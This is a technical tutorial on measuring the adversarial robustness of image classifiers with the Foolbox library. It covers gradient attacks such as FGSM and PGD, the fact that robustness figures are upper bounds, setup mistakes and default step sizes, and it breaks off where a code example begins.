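# Gradient-based attacks in Foolbox and how the choice of attack changes measured robustness

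## What an adversarial attack measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial attack starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and searches for a small change to the pixel values that makes the classifier get it wrong. Researchers run attacks mainly to measure robustness. They count a classifier as robust if the attack needs large changes or succeeds on few pictures. Foolbox, an open-source Python library, collects many such attacks for this purpose.

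Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, got malicious PDF files past a detector by following the slope of the detector's score while keeping each altered file within a maximum distance of the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did something similar to deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the model still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise is a poor test of robustness in this sense, because robustness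 here concerns the worst change of a given size, which random sampling hardly ever finds.

### Logits, loss and the input gradient

For each input x, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

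p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, usually to raise the loss.

To know which way to change the input, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L(x). This is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses, computes the whole list efficiently. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, describe gradient-based attacks as resting on one approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope in the neighbourhood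 of x:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + d · ∇L(x)

Here d is the change to the input, and the dot means multiplying each entry of d by the matching gradient entry and adding up the products.

As an example, an image has only two pixel values, x = (0.5, 0.6), and a classifier computes the logits 3x₁ + x₂ for "cat" and x₁ + 2x₂ for "dog". The logits are 2.1 and 1.7, so the model correctly returns "cat", with probability 0.599 and loss 0.513. The gradient of the loss is (−0.803, 0.401), so lowering the first value or raising the second increases the loss, and the first has twice the effect for the same size of change. If the first value is lowered by 0.1 and the second raised by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.513 + 0.080 + 0.040 = 0.633. The true loss is slightly higher, at 0.644, because the loss curves upward. The logits are now 1.9 and 1.8, so the model still narrowly returns "cat".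 With changes of 0.14 instead of 0.1, it returns "dog".

The gradient in this toy case points in the same direction everywhere because the logits are linear in the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that for logistic regression, a classifier of this form, a single step along the signs of the gradient is the most damaging change of its size. In a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s, such a step, moving every pixel by 0.25, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the input changes, so the best direction at the start may be a bad one a little further on.

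Changes of 0.1 would be easy to see in a photograph, and real attacks succeed with much smaller ones. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the large number of input values. Suppose a model adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. Changing each value by only ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01, a change of 1/255 per value (one step on the usual 8-bit brightness scale) shifts the sum by about 5.9, which could change the predicted class even if the model favoured it by a wide margin. This argument is a proof for linear models and only a hypothesis for deep networks, but the success of such a crude linear step against deep networks is decent evidence for it.

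Some attacks do not use gradients. Rauber and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use only the model's probabilities or logits, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final class. Gradient-based attacks require access to the model's internals, but they get much more information from each pass through the model.

### The size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model meets a stated failure condition, usually that it returns a wrong class. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, the d of the formula above. "Slightly" needs a distance measure, and four are common:

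- L0 distance is the number of values that changed.
- L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L-infinity distance is the largest single change.

The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) has size 2 in L0, 0.2 in L1, 0.141 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. The smallest change that leads to a wrong answer also depends on the measure. To bring the toy classifier to the point where "cat" and "dog" tie, the smallest L-infinity change moves both values by 0.133. The smallest L1 change moves only the first value, by 0.2. The smallest L2 change is (−0.16, 0.08), with length 0.179. All three distances are correct for the same model and input, so a reported distance can't be interpreted unless its measure is named.

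### Two statements of robustness and the curve that holds both

Rauber and colleagues define the robustness R of a model as the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation:

ρ(x) = the minimum over d of distance(x, x + d), such that x + d is adversarial

R = the average of ρ(x) over many inputs x

They credit the definition to Szegedy and colleagues, who had already reported such averages for MNIST classifiers. The average was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.14 for a heavily regularised linear classifier. (These are root-mean-square changes per pixel; over 784 pixels, 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6.) The linear classifier looks more than twice as robust by this measure, but it misclassified 20% of the test digits, against 1.64% for the network.

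The other common measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε, a fixed budget. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on the worst-case perturbation for each input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that one can estimate average-case performance by averaging over a few hundred samples, but that no such shortcut exists for the worst case.

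Both numbers are computed from the same list of smallest distances. Suppose a model has five test inputs with ρ = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, where the model gets the first input wrong without any attack. R is 0.03. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is 40%, since two of the five distances exceed it. A plot of robust accuracy against the budget starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, and drops by 20 percentage points each time the budget reaches another input's distance. The area under the curve is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.03, which equals R. The two are equal for any model, as long as inputs that were wrong without an attack count as distance zero.

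*Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed this view in 2019 (*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots the error instead of the accuracy, so its curves rise), and the reason to prefer a curve is that curves cross. Imagine a second model whose five distances are all 0.025. At a budget of 0.02 it scores 100% against the first model's 40%. At 0.03 it scores zero and the first model still has its 40%. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found the same thing in real models. They attacked five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with Foolbox's version of a standard L-infinity attack. Turned from errors into robust accuracies, their results are:

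| Training method | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked inputs) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for L1 and L-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 but last of the four robust methods at 8/255. A paper can therefore make a method look better, without any dishonesty, by reporting only the budget that favors it. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. The problem persists with better models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under L2 distance and found that 17 moved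 by at least five places as the budget varied.

One run of an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation is enough to draw the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, since it gives a distance for each input and the distances can then be sorted. An attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a binary search over budgets, done separately for each input, is more efficient.

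### Why the result is an upper bound

The arithmetic above assumes that the distances ρ(x) are known, but for a network of realistic size they are not. Rauber and colleagues call finding the true minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting", and an attack is a heuristic for getting near it.

A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that input, and anyone can check this by feeding it the adversarial example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible explanations for a failed attack: the model is robust at that input, or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

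An attack on the toy classifier that changes only the second pixel value can raise it from 0.6 to the permitted maximum of 1.0. Both logits are then 2.5, and this tie does not change the prediction to "dog". Someone who relied on this attack would report that the model withstands any budget on this input, even though changing both values by 0.14 is enough to fool it.

Barring a bug, such as an attack that oversteps its budget, the distance an attack finds is at least as large as the true smallest distance. The measured average is therefore an upper bound on R, and the measured curve of robust accuracy lies on or above the true curve at every budget. Noise can push most machine learning measurements up or down, but the error here only makes the model look more robust than it is. A better attack on the same model and inputs can only show that the earlier figure was too high.

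On very small networks, researchers can compute the true smallest perturbation and compare it with the one an attack finds. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) did this and found that in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best result from an iterative gradient-based attack. If the attack returned a perturbation of 0.10, the true minimum might be 0.06 or 0.07, and a robust accuracy measured at a budget of 0.08 would wrongly count that input as safe. As Biggio and colleagues had already warned, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. When the researchers first took a small step from the original image towards the known minimum, the same descent reached it, which showed that the problem was the starting point rather than the gradient.

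The true robust accuracy of larger networks can't be computed in practice, but comparing attacks still shows the least by which the weaker one overestimates it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a gap of over 22 percentage points between the robust accuracies that two attacks gave for one MNIST classifier. The higher figure was too high by at least that much, and the lower one may be too high as well. Zimmermann and colleagues built a test that plants an adversarial example within the perturbation budget and checks whether an attack finds it. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test.

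Comparisons between models are affected most when an attack overestimates robustness. If an attack leaves one model with a robust accuracy of 50% and another with 45%, the true values could be 20% and 44%. The ranking is reliable only if the attack overestimates both accuracies by about the same amount, and a defence that happens to obstruct the attack will move a model up the ranking without making it any harder to fool.

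Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given input, and the bound is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) obtained the exact robust accuracy of some MNIST classifiers in this way, but Carlini and colleagues warn that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable, so robustness is usually measured with attacks.

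## Setting up a measurement in Foolbox

### Origins and current state

Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released Foolbox in 2017. Because any single attack can fail, they wanted to run as many attacks as possible on each input and keep the smallest perturbation found. They wrote that this was difficult because the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to one deep learning framework (the software used to build and run a network), and implementations of the same attack often differed in their details. Foolbox offered more than 15 attacks through a single interface that worked with six frameworks.

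The library has five elements:

- The model takes an input and returns a prediction.
- The criterion is the condition that makes an input count as adversarial. The default is any wrong class. A stricter one requires the original class to drop out of the k most likely classes.
- The distance measures the size of a perturbation.
- The attack is the algorithm that searches for a perturbation.
- The adversarial is the result. In the first versions it was an object that held the changed input, the size of the change, and the model, criterion and distance used to find it.

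In 2017, Foolbox users chose the distance separately from the attack, and each attack tuned its own settings to find the smallest perturbation it could. Even the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the signs of the gradient, searched for the smallest step that worked. In the current version 3, the distance is part of the attack, so `LinfPGD` and `L2PGD` are two different attacks, and the user sets the perturbation budget for FGSM. An FGSM result from Foolbox in 2018 therefore comes from a different procedure than one from 2026.

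Version 3 was a complete rewrite. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Foolbox Native* that the original attacks ran in NumPy, Python's general array library, which let them work with every framework but made them slower. The new attacks use EagerPy, a layer that passes the same commands to PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and they process whole batches of images at once.

Development has since almost stopped. As of May 2026, the newest version was still 3.3.4, from about 2024, according to *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. The previous version dates from about 2022. Around January 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page listed 29 open issues and no code changes in the preceding year, but 4,305 downloads in the latest month. Rauber and colleagues test Foolbox with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, but expect newer versions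 to work. An unchanging library makes results easier to reproduce, but nobody is likely to fix the remaining bugs or add new attacks.

### A run, step by step

The program below measures the robust accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard classifier for ImageNet photographs. It shortens Foolbox's official example *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, specifies the criterion explicitly, and loads the network's weights using the method preferred in current versions of torchvision.

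```python
import foolbox as fb
import torchvision

net = torchvision.models.resnet18(weights="IMAGENET1K_V1")
net.eval()

normalise = {"axis": -3,
             "std": [0.229, 0.224, 0.225],
             "mean": [0.485, 0.456, 0.406]}
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=normalise)

images, labels = fb.samples(fmodel, dataset="imagenet", batchsize=16)
print("clean:", fb.accuracy(fmodel, images, labels))

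criterion = fb.criteria.Misclassification(labels)
budgets = [0.0, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.01]
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, criterion, epsilons=budgets)

for eps, row in zip(budgets, success):
    print(eps, 1 - row.float().mean().item())
```

**Wrapping the model.** `PyTorchModel` puts the network behind Foolbox's common interface. The bounds are the smallest and largest values a pixel may take, and the attack has to stay between them. ResNet-18 also needs normalised input, so the wrapper subtracts each colour channel's mean from its pixel values and divides by the channel's standard deviation. `axis` gives the position of the colour channels, which is third from the end in PyTorch. Because the wrapper does the normalising, the attack changes ordinary pixel values between 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.01 is 1% of the brightness range. The gradient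 passes through the normalisation automatically.

**Checking clean accuracy** means measuring the model's accuracy without any attack. *foolbox-native*, the prototype of version 3, gives 0.9375 for ResNet-18 on 16 sample images. That is 15 correct out of 16, and each image changes the result by 6.25 percentage points. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points with 16 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. The `samples` function is only for trying things out, and a real measurement needs images from the test set.

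**Setting the criterion.** `Misclassification(labels)` accepts any wrong class. Passing `labels` in its place does the same, and many examples use that shortcut. `TargetedMisclassification` takes a list with one wrong class per image and accepts only that class for each image.

**Choosing the budgets.** The official example uses 13 budgets from 0 to 1.0, eight of which are smaller than one brightness step (1/255). An undefended network can fail even at these budgets, although saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase any change of less than half a step. Models trained for robustness need to be tested at larger budgets.

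A fixed-budget attack needs a separate full run for each budget. `LinfPGD` takes 40 steps by default, so testing 13 budgets requires 520 gradient computations per image. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation, so it needs only one run regardless of the number of budgets.

Foolbox's developer guide, *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, explains that the attack returns the raw images, the clipped images and a table of successes. The raw images are the attack's unmodified output, so their perturbations may exceed the budget. Foolbox makes the clipped images by shrinking any perturbation that exceeds the budget until it fits. The success table has one row per budget and one column per image, and each entry records whether the image is adversarial within that budget.

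The toy classifier from the previous section shows how raw and clipped results differ. Its input was (0.5, 0.6), and changing both values by 0.14 turned "cat" into "dog". Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds this change and the user has asked for budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The raw result is (0.36, 0.74) for both. The clipped result for 0.1 is (0.4, 0.7), which the model still classifies as "cat", so the entry in the success table is false. For 0.2, the change is within the budget, so clipping has no effect and the entry is true.

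For each budget, robust accuracy is one minus the share of images on which the attack succeeds. If it succeeds on 12 of 16 images, robust accuracy is 25%. An image the model already misclassifies counts as a success at budget zero, so robust accuracy at that budget should equal clean accuracy. As a second check, the official example feeds the clipped images back to the model, recomputes the accuracy and prints the size of each perturbation. It uses the clipped images because some of the attack's raw images may exceed the budget.

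To get the average smallest distance instead of a robust accuracy, one runs a minimum-norm attack with `epsilons=None`, which turns clipping off, and measures the distance between each returned image and its original. Version 3 returns an image even when the attack fails, and the distance to that image is meaningless, so the success table is needed here too, to identify the failures. Foolbox's *FAQ* explains that in version 2 a failed attack had an infinite distance, so a single failure made the average infinite.

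### Mistakes that spoil a run

A run with a faulty set-up often finishes normally and prints a plausible number. Set-up mistakes can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, so the earlier rule that an attack cannot underestimate robustness holds only if the set-up is correct.

#### Normalising twice

Many PyTorch programs normalise images as they load them. If the wrapper normalises them again, the network receives images unlike any it was trained on. A mid-grey red value of 0.5 becomes 0.066 after the first normalisation and −1.83 after the second, which is close to the value for black, −2.12. The easiest sign to spot is a sharp drop in clean accuracy. The FAQ recommends comparing the wrapped model's logits with those from one's own evaluation code. For the same image, they should agree up to rounding.

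Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox attacks have checked that their inputs lie within the bounds. Normalised images fail this check because their values run from about −2.1 to 2.6. A user might try to fix this by removing the preprocessing from the wrapper and widening the bounds. Clean accuracy is then correct again, but the attack's budget is now in normalised units. A budget of 0.03 allows a change of only about 0.007 in the original pixels, less than a quarter of the stated size, so the model looks far more robust than it is. The bounds are also slightly wrong, because black is −2.12 in the red channel but −1.80 in the blue one, and a single pair of bounds can't fit both. Loading the images without normalising them and leaving that step to the wrapper solves these problems.

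#### Wrong bounds

The check in version 3.3.3 catches bounds that are too narrow, such as (0, 1) for pixels between 0 and 255, but not bounds that are too wide. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the user enters (0, 255), every input lies within the bounds, and the attack can raise pixel values above 1, the value for white. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, since the unattacked images are unchanged, but a maximum above 1 in the returned images does. Some of the adversarial examples found with these bounds are not valid images, so robust accuracy can come out too low.

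#### Budgets in the wrong units

Papers often write an L-infinity budget as "8", meaning 8 steps out of 255. For inputs between 0 and 1, the correct value is 8/255, or 0.031. A budget of 8 would let the attack replace the whole picture, and robust accuracy would fall to zero for practically any model. The opposite mistake is to use a budget of 0.031 for inputs between 0 and 255, which allows a change of only about a thirtieth of one brightness step. Robust accuracy then stays close to clean accuracy, and someone who hopes the defence works might not question the result.

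Old code is a common source of this mistake. Up to version 2, Foolbox multiplied budgets by the input range, so 0.1 always meant 10% of that range. Version 3 takes budgets in the units of the input. The TensorFlow example in *foolbox-native* uses a model that takes pixels from 0 to 255, so it multiplies its budget of 0.03 by 255. A budget copied unchanged from an older tutorial to such a model is 255 times too small. The `transform_bounds` method of Foolbox's model wrappers returns the model with new bounds and adjusts the preprocessing to match, so one can put all models on the scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them.

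#### A model left in training mode

Some layers work differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales values by the average and spread of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. If a model is left in training mode, the same input typically gives different logits on two runs, or images marked as adversarial turn out not to be when the user checks them. Foolbox prints a warning when a PyTorch model is in training mode.

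Calling `eval()` after an attack has run in training mode does not restore the original model, because batch normalisation in training mode also updates the stored averages that the network uses in evaluation mode. In a post on PyTorch's forum, *Resnet101 sensitive to previous evaluations in train mode?*, a user ran one photograph through a ResNet-101 in training mode, switched back, and found that an output value for it had changed from 13.77 to 13.30. An attack makes dozens of such passes with adversarial images, so anyone who has run one in training mode should reload the weights before starting again.

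#### Probabilities in place of logits

Foolbox's attacks need logits, but some models end with a softmax layer and return probabilities. Using such a model unchanged is an easy mistake to miss because softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the clean accuracy is still correct. If a model's outputs are never negative and sum to 1 for every image, they are probabilities.

DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by dividing the gap between their scores by the rate at which that gap shrinks. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 10 higher than the logit for "dog". After softmax, the gap between their scores is 0.9999, and it shrinks by only 0.00009 for each unit that the logit gap shrinks. DeepFool would then estimate that the logit gap has to shrink by about 11,000, when 10 would be enough. Its first step would be about 1,100 times too long,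 and the distance it reports can be far too large.

In version 1 of Foolbox, the wrapper for Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, let users declare whether a model returned logits or probabilities, according to the older documentation. The wrappers in version 3 have no such setting. Keras's ready-made ResNet-50 returns probabilities unless the user sets `classifier_activation=None`. The TensorFlow example in *foolbox-native* loads it without doing so, so anyone who copies that example attacks a model that returns probabilities.

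### The gradient-based attacks

The Foolbox documentation lists the following gradient-based attacks. "Steps" gives the default number, and "9 × 10,000" means up to nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

| Family | Attack | Distance | Steps | Method in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fast gradient (`FGM`, `FGSM`) | L2, L-infinity | 1 | One step along the gradient or its signs |
| Fixed budget | Basic iterative method | L2, L-infinity | 10 | Several smaller steps |
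| Fixed budget | Projected gradient descent (`L2PGD`, `LinfPGD`) | L2, L-infinity | 50 for L2, 40 for L-infinity | Smaller steps from a random starting point |
| Fixed budget | Virtual adversarial attack | L2 | Set by the user | Moves the output probabilities away from their original values |
| Minimum norm | DeepFool | L2, L-infinity | 50 | Steps towards the nearest class boundary of a linear approximation |
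| Minimum norm | Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 9 × 10,000 | Trades the size of the change against success |
| Minimum norm | EAD | L1 mixed with L2 | 9 × 10,000 | The same trade-off with a penalty on the sum of changes |
| Minimum norm | NewtonFool | L2 | 100 | Lowers the probability of the original class |
| Minimum norm | Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) | L2 | 100 | Grows or shrinks the budget by 5% after each step |
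| Minimum norm | Brendel–Bethge | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | 1,000 | Follows the class boundary towards the original image |
| Minimum norm | Fast minimum-norm (FMN) | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | 100 | Adjusts the budget after each step, for any of the four distances |

Version 3.3.2 added AdamPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that uses the Adam optimiser, but the documentation's list of attacks omits it. Foolbox also includes attacks that need no gradients, such as random noise, blurring and the Boundary Attack.

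Foolbox has more gradient-based attacks for L2 than for any other norm. For L0, it has only two, Brendel–Bethge and FMN.

The default settings also differ greatly in how many gradients they compute, so two attacks run with their defaults do not have an equal chance to succeed. FGSM computes one gradient per image and budget, while Carlini–Wagner may compute 90,000 per image. SecML is a toolkit that can run Foolbox's attacks and count their model calls. In a SecML tutorial that used lower settings, projected gradient descent with 100 steps computed 100 gradients, and Carlini–Wagner with nine rounds of 100 steps computed 900.

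### Other toolkits

CleverHans, the first library of adversarial attacks, initially supported only TensorFlow and later added PyTorch and JAX. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope, with support for many frameworks and both attacks and defences, whereas Foolbox is almost entirely a collection of attacks. In 2020 Rauber and colleagues wrote that ART had taken over the original Foolbox's design and its slowness, but that comparison is now six years old. Torchattacks and Adversarial Library (AdvLib) are for PyTorch only. DeepRobust covers attacks and defences for image classifiers and for networks that process graphs. SecML also handles older kinds of classifier. Its Foolbox tutorial attacks a support vector machine with two input values and plots the attack's path across the plane.

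It is harder to establish which of these toolkits are still actively maintained in 2026. The last major version of CleverHans came out in 2021, while new versions of ART were still appearing in 2025. A request for Torchattacks to support PyTorch 2.5 had been open for nine months as of July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*. The status of AdvLib, DeepRobust and SecML is unclear, so the date of the latest code change is worth checking before building an evaluation on any of them.

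## Attacks that work within a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack takes an input x, its correct class and a budget ε, and looks for a perturbation no larger than ε that makes the model misclassify x. Misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so the attack increases a loss instead, assuming that a high enough loss will coincide with a wrong class. The result depends on which loss the attack uses and how it updates the perturbation.

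### One step

Near x, the loss is roughly L(x) + d · g, where d is the perturbation and g is the gradient at x. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) picks the d that makes this approximation as large as possible. Under an L-infinity budget, each value can move by up to ε whatever the other values do, so the attack can maximise each product dᵢ × gᵢ separately. The largest possible product is ε × |gᵢ|, and a move of ε in the direction of the gradient's sign achieves it:

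x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Every input value with a nonzero gradient moves the same distance, however small its gradient, while values with zero gradient don't move.

An L2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a large change to one value leaves less for the others. The dot product of two vectors with fixed lengths is largest when they point the same way, and the best step therefore follows the gradient itself:

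x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the predicted rise in loss is ε × ‖g‖₂. Foolbox calls this attack the fast gradient method, `FGM`. For the toy classifier from the first section, whose gradient was (−0.803, 0.401), an L-infinity step of 0.1 is (−0.1, 0.1) and should raise the loss by 0.120. An L2 step of the same size is (−0.089, 0.045) and should raise it by 0.090.

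The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a "Fast Gradient L∞" method that divides the gradient by its largest entry. On the toy classifier, this gives (−0.1, 0.05) and a predicted rise of only 0.100. Foolbox's `LinfFastGradientAttack` has a similar name but is FGSM.

Both steps are optimal only for the linear approximation. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 0.03 and then lowers it, so that beyond 0.06 the loss is below its starting value. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.1, and the model then assigns the correct class a higher probability than before. The survey cites ImageNet results consistent with this, in which FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% at budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A budget 16 times as large therefore added at most six percentage points.

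FGSM is also weak evidence about the robustness of a model trained on FGSM examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. We can't tell from a one-step attack whether the network became more robust or its loss only started to curve within the length of one step, which would make FGSM less effective.

### Many small steps

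The basic iterative method (BIM) computes a new gradient after each of several smaller steps of size α:

x_0 = x

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

P is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget if a step has taken it outside. For L-infinity, it limits the change in each value to ε in either direction. For L2, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer, and the step follows the normalised gradient instead of the gradient's signs. In both cases, the attack also clips pixel values to the permitted range.

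With BIM's default step of 0.2ε, the pixel in the example above moves to 0.02, then to 0.04, then alternates between the two. It ends 0.01 from the best value of 0.03, far better than FGSM's 0.1, but the fixed step size keeps it from getting any closer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop as BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget. A second run may therefore take a different path and reach a better local maximum, whereas rerunning BIM gives the same result.

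Foolbox's use of the names has changed between versions. In earlier versions, `ProjectedGradientDescent` starts from the original image by default and `RandomPGD` is a separate attack, according to the documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*. In version 3, `LinfPGD` and `L2PGD` start from a random point unless the user sets `random_start=False`. SecML wraps Foolbox's BIM but gives it 50 steps of 0.025ε and a random start, which are Foolbox's defaults for L2 PGD.

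### How far the default settings reach

By default, Foolbox runs L-infinity PGD for 40 steps of ε/30, so no value can move more than 1.33ε in total. The documentation bases this step size on a step of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. PGD can start a value at one edge of the budget, but these steps can't move it to the opposite edge, which is 2ε away. BIM takes 10 steps of 0.2ε, enough to cover that distance, although it can't start a value at the edge.

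How much this matters depends on how the random start works, which the documentation describes only as random. Other implementations, such as *multi restart pgd attack*, a script on GitHub, draw each value's change uniformly between −ε and ε. To check an installed copy of Foolbox, one can attack a plain grey image with `abs_stepsize=0.0`, which keeps the attack at its starting point, and plot a histogram of the changes, which is flat if the start is uniform.

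With a uniform start, a linear model and no limits on pixel values, a value that should rise reaches the upper edge if it starts above −0.33ε, which has a probability of 2/3. The remaining third end between 0.33ε and ε, at 0.67ε on average. The overall average is (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.67)ε = 0.89ε. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so one FGSM step is a stronger attack here than 40 steps of default PGD.

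| Attack with default settings | Steps | Total travel | Share of the best possible rise on a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, FGM | 1 × ε | ε | 100% |
| BIM, L-infinity or L2 | 10 × 0.2ε | 2ε | 100% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 40 × ε/30 | 1.33ε | 89% on average |
| PGD, L2 | 50 × 0.025ε | 1.25ε | about 85% |

The L2 figure applies to a starting point drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε around a large image. Such a point is nearly always close to the ball's surface, in a direction from the image almost at right angles to the gradient, and 50 steps are too few to move it all the way round to the gradient's direction.

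On the toy classifier with a budget of 0.14, FGSM always turns "cat" into "dog", whereas default PGD succeeds in about 52% of runs. Restarts solve this problem for two pixels, but not for a linear model with 150,528 inputs of similar weight, because the average change over so many inputs is close to 0.89ε in every run. PGD with a budget of 8/255 then has about the same effect as FGSM with 7.1/255. With `steps=60`, L-infinity PGD can reach the far edge of the allowed range from any start, and with 100 steps, L2 PGD gets about 99% of the possible rise.

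Deep networks aren't linear, and recomputing the gradient at each step usually more than makes up for the shortfall on them. But adversarial training tends to make a network's loss more nearly linear around its inputs, so the shortfall deserves attention with adversarially trained models, whose robustness people most want to measure.

### More steps and more restarts

In 2018, these same settings made two weak defences look strong. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches an image with its adversarial version, and they reported that it raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two variants take less computation and need no adversarial examples: clean logit pairing, which uses pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large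 logits.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these models and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD. On MNIST, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, they began with 40 steps of ε/30, Foolbox's current default. They next searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then restarted the attack many times from new random points. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

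| MNIST model | 40 steps of 0.033ε | 200 steps of 0.65ε | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 65.6 points for logit squeezing and 7.2 for adversarial training, so no standard correction could convert the accuracies in the table's first column into those in the last. Larger and more numerous steps account for about half of the drop for logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues changed step size and step count together, so the table does not separate their effects. The restarts alone account for the other 34 points. Plots of the loss around individual images show that the two low-compute methods had left the surface full of local maxima, so for some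 images only a rare starting point led to a high loss.

If one run fools the model on an image with probability q, then at least one of r independent runs does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.001, ten runs succeed about 1% of the time and 10,000 runs almost always do. But 10,000 runs of 200 steps require two million gradients per image, and few evaluations can compute that many. On CIFAR-10, a smaller attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts lowered the measured accuracy of a model trained with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7%, and that of an adversarially trained model from 16.0% to 6.7%.

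These defences are now history, but the test is still worth copying. In Foolbox 3, an attack's `repeat` method reruns it and keeps the best result for each image. With the model, images and budgets from the previous section, ten runs look like this:

```python
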